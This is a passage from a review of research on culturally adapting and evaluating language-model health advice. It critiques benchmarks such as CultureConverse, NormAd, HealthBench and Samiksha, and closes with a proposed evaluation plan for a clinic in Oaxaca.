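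An adapted reply can still include a stereotype. In the paper's example, the reply to the Sudanese teenager says that Arab cultures expect men to be stoic, then suggests talking to a relative or friend he trusts. The suggestion makes good use of what he wrote about therapy, but the remark about Arab men adds nothing to it, and he may not see himself that way.

Two psychologists then rated 200 replies. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies neither caused new distress nor worsened existing distress, compared with 28% of those from Reddit users. They also considered 88% of the models' replies useful for training psychology students, about half of them after minor changes. These figures don't show that adaptation helped, because the psychologists compared adapted replies with Reddit comments and not with the same models' unadapted replies. A quick comment from a stranger is also a low standard.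 The psychologists worried that a model could miss signs that someone needs clinical help.

A study of users' own well-being provides better evidence. For the doctoral thesis *Cultural Adaptation and Evaluation of LLM-Driven Mental Health Conversational Agents*, Xie (2025) developed a chatbot for people who care for a family member, as the child in the diabetes case does. Xie first asked Chinese American caregivers about their difficulties, then worked with specialists to build a database of these difficulties with examples of good responses. The chatbot looks up relevant entries during the conversation. Chinese American and Latino caregivers found its replies more empathic and culturally responsive than those of a chatbot adapted only through its prompt or one with no adaptation.

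Xie also ran a randomised study with Chinese American caregivers, in which the adapted chatbot improved near-term emotional well-being and got higher ratings for cultural competence than the unadapted one. The result is encouraging for a method that starts with what caregivers say they find hard, but it is unclear whether the benefit lasts.

### When Spanish prompts do worse than English ones

A chatbot for Mexican caregivers would presumably work in Spanish, but *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, April 2026) found that this can make a chatbot worse at responding to users' emotions. The paper relied on an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that connect people, such as friendly feelings and guilt,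 more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans said the reverse.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, do the same rating task as the human participants while answering as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. A model gained a point for each of eight human patterns it reproduced and lost a point for each one it reversed. All six models scored one to four points higher when the Mexican and Chilean prompts were in English rather than Spanish. The researchers suggest that models have learned more about Latin Americans from English text than from Spanish text.

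A more mundane explanation is that models use the six-point scale differently in Spanish. All the changes were in patterns that compare the two groups, such as Latin Americans being more expressive overall, while the patterns within each group stayed the same. The original set-up compared Spanish answers with English ones, so a difference in how a model uses the scale would look like a cultural error. Using English for everyone removes this problem. The study is a good reason to test a Spanish service separately, but weaker evidence that models know less about Mexicans in Spanish.

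Besides the problem with language, all six models had European Americans express connecting emotions more strongly than asserting ones, the reverse of what real European Americans did. The models' answers also varied too little, as did those of models given profiles. For Mexicans, the models' answers were as varied as if they had used about 3.3 of the six options equally often, compared with 5.3 for real Mexicans.

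The study also had the models imitate people rather than help them, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to a caregiver's own guilt or anger. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a support chatbot that always expresses connecting emotions could seem intrusive to users who expect more reserve.

### Details that emerge over several turns

In a real conversation, a user may mention something important only after the model has given advice. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on conversations like this. GPT-5 mini plays users from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia, with 58 identities such as Javanese Muslim or Hoa Chinese. Each scenario has a list of taboos and criteria for success that the tested model can't see, and the simulated user reveals the details in three to five stages. The scenarios cover seven areas of life. The health scenarios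 include combining prescribed drugs with herbal remedies, customs after childbirth, decisions at the end of life, care of ageing relatives and the stigma of mental illness.

In one published conversation, a young Chinese Indonesian woman wants a cheap present for her grandmother's 70th birthday that doesn't suggest bad luck. The model's ideas include homemade jam. When she mentions two messages later that her grandmother has mild diabetes, the model suggests jams with little or no added sugar, in portions of about a tablespoon, and tells her to check any medical limits with the family or a doctor. It keeps the present suitable for the occasion and changes only the part that affects her grandmother's health.

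GPT-5 mini also served as the judge, scoring helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 18 models on 14,610 conversations each, half in English and half in a local language. Average scores ranged from 3.25 for Mistral Small to 4.28 for GPT-5 mini, which may have had an advantage because it also played the user and judged the answers. GPT-5.4 avoided every hidden taboo and safety problem in 91.0% of conversations, compared with 68.4% for Mistral Small. These figures combine all seven areas, so a model with a good average could still do badly on health.

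Tan and colleagues checked the judge against 42 people from the relevant regions. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, which is a loose standard on a five-point scale. Scenarios with added cultural friction or taboos lowered scores in all 18 models, but only by 0.04 to 0.08 points. Either the models handled the extra difficulty well or the scenarios added little of it.

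The Gemini models scored 0.10 to 0.25 points higher in the local language than in English, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored lower. A developer therefore can't rely on results from another model or task to choose the language for a health service.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 27,860 conversations with perfect scores. In English, its helpfulness rose from 2.70 to 3.06, but its honesty fell from 3.16 to 3.05. Even a small fall in honesty is undesirable in a model that might have to tell a family that a trusted remedy doesn't work.

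The test also rewards some guesses about a person's background and penalizes some direct questions. In one scenario, a woman in Singapore is cooking for a client from Kelantan, a state in Malaysia, who calls himself "Encik" (a Malay form of "Mr") and likes village-style food. To pass, a model has to infer that he is probably Muslim and avoid pork and alcohol. It fails if it asks about his religion directly, but it can suggest asking him about dietary restrictions. In the published conversation, the model told her to assume that he was Muslim and to ask what he could eat. That is reasonable for a dinner, but when the question is about the mother's dizziness, a model should ask without guessing.

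## Testing adaptation with the communities concerned

In CultureConverse and CCBench-Health, language models simulated the users and graded the answers. A clinic in Oaxaca that wants to know whether adapted advice suits its patients eventually has to ask them, but responses from different communities are hard to compare.

If people in Oaxaca rate a chatbot's answers about diabetes 4.2 out of 5 on average and people in Madrid rate them 3.8, the chatbot may serve Oaxaca better, or people there may give higher marks in general. The two groups may also understand the question differently. "Does the answer respect the family's role?" could make one rater think of who cooks and another of who decides about treatment. Translators can't catch this on their own, so researchers should ask a few people in each place to explain the question in their own words.

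The raters also have to belong to the community. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people living outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped depictions of it as representative.

A safer comparison has each community rate both an adapted answer and a plain one. Suppose the adapted answers score 4.2 in Oaxaca and 3.8 in Madrid, while the plain answers score 4.1 and 3.3. Oaxaca's score for the adapted answers is higher, but adaptation raised it by only 0.1 points, compared with 0.5 in Madrid. The combined averages, 4.0 for adapted answers and 3.7 for plain ones, would hide that adaptation did almost nothing for Oaxaca, so researchers need to report each community separately.

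### How the format of a question changes a model's apparent values

Researchers often test cultural alignment by asking a model survey questions and treating the answers as its values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the answers stay the same when the format changes. It covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which newer models have since replaced.

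In one experiment, language models answered 180 questions from international surveys, such as how important religion is in life. The researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's values towards another's just because "1" now stood for "not at all important".

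Another test looked at preferences that show up in decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 pairs. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, the largest shift in these tests. Changing the number of points on the rating scale shifted preferences much less, by at most 0.088. The sizes are hard to compare, because some large shifts were not statistically significant while much smaller ones were.

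Khan and colleagues count the role given to the model as another trivial change. But the hiring manager in their prompt works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", a detail missing from the prompts for the job applicant and the career coach. This detail is a reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role made the most difference on long-term orientation.

They then asked the models to answer as a typical person from each country. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries represent a population better than a model does. If the human figures are country averages, as they seem to be, part of this gap is unavoidable. Two countries that average 2.4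 and 2.6 on a four-point question are only 0.2 apart, but a model that has to choose a whole number can't get closer than 0.4 to either.

A further experiment tested whether a country's scores on a few of Hofstede's dimensions predict which countries it resembles overall. One or two dimensions predicted this hardly better than chance. The same was true of real people's scores, so the result is a reason to test models on more subjects but little evidence against the models.

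An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and inferred that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also got an unequal ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. The forced choice may have revealed a slight leaning that would never affect an answer in practice, or the neutral option may have let the model avoid the question. A test of medical values could easily have the same problem. If a question asks whether the patient or the family should decide, and "ask the patient" isn't an option, every model will appear to have a view.

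Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such tests are worthless. They recommend that researchers register their designs in advance, as social scientists do, and try to overturn their own results by varying the method. Nguyen and Ahmad later ran this kind of check with 30 wordings of one prompt. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) addresses a different distortion. The models it tested gave similar answers for every country, near the middle of the scale, so they would by default look well aligned with a country whose values were also near the middle. Its measure of alignment therefore also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

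### Knowing a custom and judging behaviour

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of a culture instead of asking for its values. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to think of customs from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. These contributors used a model to help turn each custom into a multiple-choice question, which they could then revise until it was hard for a model to answer. Five people from the region, recruited by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before the age of 18, checked each question. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions.

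OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, got 89.6% right, compared with 92.4% for people. A rule that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name got 40.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore made a harder version of the test, in which a model must label each of the four options true or false and gets credit only if all four labels are right. o1 scored about 61% on this version.

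Much of that drop comes from the scoring. A model that is right about each option 88.5% of the time, independently, gets all four right 61% of the time (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61). The models' lower scores on questions with several right answers are more informative. For example, when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model that selects chopsticks but not spoons has learned the stereotype. On average, models scored 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points.

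Requiring four out of five people to agree makes the answers reliable, but it also removes disputed customs, which are the ones a model most needs to ask the user about. The rule removed over 40% of the more than 3,000 questions sent to the checkers. Even if a model knows a custom, it may not be able to use it well.

*NormAd*, by Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), comes closer to testing conduct. It contains about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the task is to judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner. The prompt includes either the relevant rule (in Egypt, leaving a little food shows appreciation), a general value with the country's name, or the country's name alone. Even with the rule, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%.

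Few of the 75 communities helped check the stories. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories, and workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked a sample of 300. The human score for judging stories with the rule provided comes from two graduate students of Indian background. They can reasonably apply a rule they are shown, but their score doesn't show that Egyptians, for example, would agree with a rule about Egypt.

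*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem with a third of the stories, for which the correct answer is "neither" because the story has nothing to do with its rule. In one example, the rule is that guests in Mexico may compliment food they don't like, and in the story Alex offers part of a meal to a friend who has just arrived. A model given the rule can work out that it doesn't apply, but a model given only "Mexico" has no reason to answer "neither", since sharing food seems acceptable.

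The audit tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given only the country's name, the models recognised an average of 4.8% of the stories whose correct answer was "neither", and Gemini recognised none. Gemini answered about 94% of the "yes" and "no" stories correctly, but its overall accuracy was 65.3% because the other 30.5% of the stories were "neither".

Singh and colleagues recommend asking whether the norm applies in the situation and whether the behaviour follows it, and reporting the two results separately. They scored each with Youden's J, which is the share of positive cases a model gets right plus the share of negative cases it gets right, minus 1, so guessing scores 0.

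| Average of seven models | Does the norm apply? | Does the behaviour follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule shown | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Value and country shown | 0.237 | not given as an average |
| Country only | 0.045 | 0.534 |

The five small open models often confused the two questions, answering that a norm did not apply when the behaviour broke it. The two larger models mostly distinguished them. For medical advice, whether a norm applies matters at least as much as whether the behaviour breaks it. A model could state the rules of Ramadan perfectly and still give the wrong advice to Amina's mother, who wasn't observing it.

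### Marking health advice by another country's rules

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests health advice in realistic conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or danger. An automatic judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total. If a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5, 3 and −6, an answer that meets all but the second scores (7 + 3 − 6) / 15, or 27%.

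Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They found 637 HealthBench conversations on the subject and used the 330 that consist of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 and declined the rest, mainly because they concerned places outside its knowledge base or needed specialist knowledge. The automatic scores were consistently low, though local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers, went through the answers to find out why.

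| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What the criterion required |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on breastfeeding in public | Legal and accepted in India; a shawl gives privacy | American legal protections and how laws vary between countries |
| Fish that are safe in pregnancy | Local low-mercury fish such as rohu and katla | A list of fish sold in the United States |
| Cost of an intrauterine device | Free in government hospitals; 150–300 rupees from a pharmacy | American insurance and a price range in dollars |
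| Depression two weeks after giving birth | Herbal tea, warm milk, meditation, see a doctor | Examples of drugs, such as sertraline |
| A period two weeks late | Common causes; a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | A test if the woman is sexually active |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Treats 48 as hours | Treats 48 as the woman's age |

The first three answers should not have lost marks, because telling a woman in Mumbai what American insurers cover would only confuse her. The published question about breastfeeding doesn't name a country, so expecting an answer to cover several is sensible for a chatbot with users everywhere. The mistake was to apply that criterion to a service whose users all live in one city. A test needs to state where the user is before anyone can write fair criteria.

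The other cases are less clear. Dey and colleagues defend the answer about depression on the grounds that the drugs need a prescription and Myna Bolo does not recommend medicines. But the woman had asked for medicine and was crying every day. The chatbot could have told her that effective drugs exist and that a doctor can prescribe them, since both facts are true in Mumbai as well as in Boston. In the bleeding case, the best reply would ask what "48" means. Because the researchers picked these cases to illustrate the problem, the cases don't show how much of the low scoring was due to culture.

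*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a similar Kenyan critique of HealthBench. The critique objects to the rubrics' reliance on expert opinion, their neglect of tropical diseases and their Western clinical assumptions. It proposes using clinical guidelines instead, but does not test this.

In Japan, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) measured the problem more systematically in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether HealthBench suits the country. The model rated 82.1% of the scenarios as suitable without changes, but only 39.1% of the criteria. The second figure may exaggerate the difference. The counts for criteria add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model apparently judged each conversation's criteria as a set. One foreign phone number could then be enough to fail a set.

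For *JHealthBench-L*, a later study, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had specialist physicians revise 79 conversations for Japan, using drafts by GPT-5.5, and two other physicians checked each one. About a third of the final 1,022 criteria needed changes specific to Japan. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a user with chest pain the Japanese emergency number and told them not to drive. It scored 0.51 with the translated criteria and 0.84 with the revised ones. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, so the foreign assumptions in HealthBench are not always American.

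The researchers also marked the same answers with both sets of criteria. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and on 7.3% of the unchanged ones, where the only cause was the judge's inconsistency. Yet the average score of the 18 models rose by only 0.027 across the whole test, and their ranking stayed much the same. A developer who looked only at the ranking would conclude that translation was good enough, but a clinic choosing which answers to correct would rely on many wrong verdicts.

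More than a third of the problems the doctors fixed during quality control were unrelated to Japan. One HealthBench criterion took away eight points for correct first-aid instructions, and another rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine. Myna Bolo may therefore have lost some marks because of plain errors in the rubrics.

### Questions written by the people who would ask them

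Revising a rubric corrects the expected answers but keeps questions that other people chose. Hamna and colleagues' project, Samiksha, started with the questions. Between June and August 2025, they interviewed five Indian organisations that work on health with local communities and drew up a list of topics. Karya, an organisation that offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, then recruited 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

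They wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. Many involve a conflict between sources of advice. One writer asks what to do when older women at home say that a baby should breastfeed immediately after birth, but hospital doctors prevent it. The older women are right by the World Health Organization's standards, so a rubric that treated family advice as myth would mark a good answer wrong. Another writer has diabetes and would rather manage without medicine, much like the mother who prefers cinnamon tea.

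The direct costs were small. Writers earned 10 rupees per question, or 8,100 rupees for all 810, which is less than $100. Raters earned 20 rupees per task. Having one person rate each answer from the three models tested and one person compare each pair of answers would cost another 97,200 rupees, or a little over $1,000. These sums exclude the training, coordination and checking, which took a lot of the staff's time. The five organisations worked unpaid.

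The 23 raters, 12 of whom had also written questions, scored answers for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. They preferred Qwen3-235B overall. Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, was a close second, and Llama 3.1 405B came last.

The community had less influence on the criteria than on the questions. The organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details, take account of the user's family and direct people to nearby care. The researchers reduced this advice to four criteria that would suit almost any chatbot, partly because each test was a single question and answer. The raters found accuracy hard to judge, and Hamna and colleagues now want experts to assess it separately.

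The writers were not typical patients either. They were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 of the 15 had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The examples they received also influenced what they wrote. A sample question about snakebite, for example, led to several about rat bites. Real questions from a chatbot's logs might have corrected this, but most made little sense without the rest of the conversation, and the researchers left them out of the ratings. The method can still be used on a larger scale, as *UPDESH* (2025) showed by collecting 4,399 questions in 11 Indian languages, on education, finance and law as well as health.

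### When a model marks the answers

Paying people to rate each new model's answers gets expensive, so developers want automatic judges. In Samiksha, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M scored the same answers as the human raters. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human scores. Agreement with the human raters was lowest on helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. Both models gave nearly everything high marks, while people penalised missing information, subtle errors and awkward language. GPT-4o also ranked Sarvam-M's answers above Qwen's, reversing the human ranking.

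Disagreement between people accounts for some of this. If two raters from the same community had a correlation of 0.4 with each other, even a perfect judge could reach only √0.4, or about 0.63, with either of them, and 0.13 is far below that. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer judges may do better.

Judges can do much better when the question is specific. In JHealthBench-L, the judge had to decide whether an answer met one stated criterion, such as telling the user to call 119. The best judge, Qwen3.8-27B, matched the doctors' agreed verdicts with a balanced F1 score of 0.851, where 1 is perfect. Two doctors marking independently scored 0.756 against each other. The judge's higher score doesn't show that it is better than a doctor, because the agreed verdicts had already settled the doctors' disagreements. A single doctor might also match those verdicts more closely than a colleague's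 first opinion. Specific criteria also don't guarantee good agreement, since GPT-5.2 agreed poorly with people on the CCBench-Health checklists.

Some automatic tests don't involve people's opinions. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write short texts about, for example, a person from China having dinner. Software then counted the dishes and how many of them were Chinese. This is an easy way to find out whether a model can name Chinese dishes in 13 languages. But training a model to score well on this test would reward it for always describing Chinese people as eating Chinese food.

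The evidence on using language models to judge medical answers comes largely from India and Japan, so a clinic in Oaxaca would have to check its own model judge against local raters. It should do this separately for each language, since a judge that works in Spanish may fail in Zapotec.

### Whether adapted advice helps

Good ratings don't show that anyone understood or followed the advice, and the research Bui and colleagues reviewed had not tested this. One study they discuss concluded that asking in English is better, but it did not test whether the English answers were more useful to the people asking. *Beyond the Rubric* showed that HealthBench marked down good local answers, but it also did not measure how well the answers served the women who use Myna Bolo.

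Nobody yet knows whether culturally adapted medical advice from a model improves health. The closest thing to a trial of such advice is Xie's randomised study of caregivers, which found a short-term benefit, but from emotional support rather than medical advice. Trials of adapted care by health workers don't answer the question either, because they tested much more than advice.

### A test for one clinic

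The clinic in Oaxaca could start with 200 questions from patients, relatives and health workers. It should recruit these people by village, language and age, as Re3Culture recruited by culture and background. People who don't read easily should be able to record their questions aloud. Each question should include where the patient gets care. When people disagree about a custom, the clinic should keep the question and record how their opinions are split.

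Two groups should then write the criteria. Doctors and pharmacists would list the facts and warnings that every answer needs, using the Mexican guideline and the clinic's own stock of medicines. Patients and relatives would list what makes advice usable, such as whether they could cook the meals and pay the bus fare, both of which came up in the Latin American workshops. Some questions should come in pairs, where a custom applies in only one version. For example, one mother might fast for a religious festival and another might skip meals to lose weight. A model fails if it gives both mothers the same advice about the festival.

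The model would answer each question with the adapted prompt, with a plain one, and with one that contains an irrelevant detail, such as a house number. The clinic should repeat this with several wordings. Local people would rate the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, and professionals would count medical errors. An automatic judge could check simple points, such as whether an answer warns about low blood sugar, once the clinic had compared its verdicts with people's on a sample in each language. The clinic should mark some answers twice to see how often verdicts change by chance. It should report results separately for Spanish and Zapotec speakers, and for older and younger people. It should also score medical errors and cultural fit separately, because a small gain in fit would not justify a rise in dangerous advice.

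If the adapted version passes, the clinic can run a trial that randomly assigns each family to the plain or the adapted chatbot. A week later, a nurse asks the patient to explain when to take the tablets and what to do if she feels faint. Suppose 60% of patients with the plain chatbot can do this, and the clinic hopes for 75% with the adapted one. The trial would need about 150 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The nurse could also ask how much the patient trusts the chatbot's advice, and whether she has changed or stopped any treatment because of the advice.

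Blood sugar is harder to study. Doctors track it with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects the average over about three months. If results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and adaptation lowers the mean result by 0.3 points, the trial needs about 390 patients in each group, so a single clinic would probably have to join with others. In both trials, the nurse should question and test the mother directly, even if her child does all the typing.
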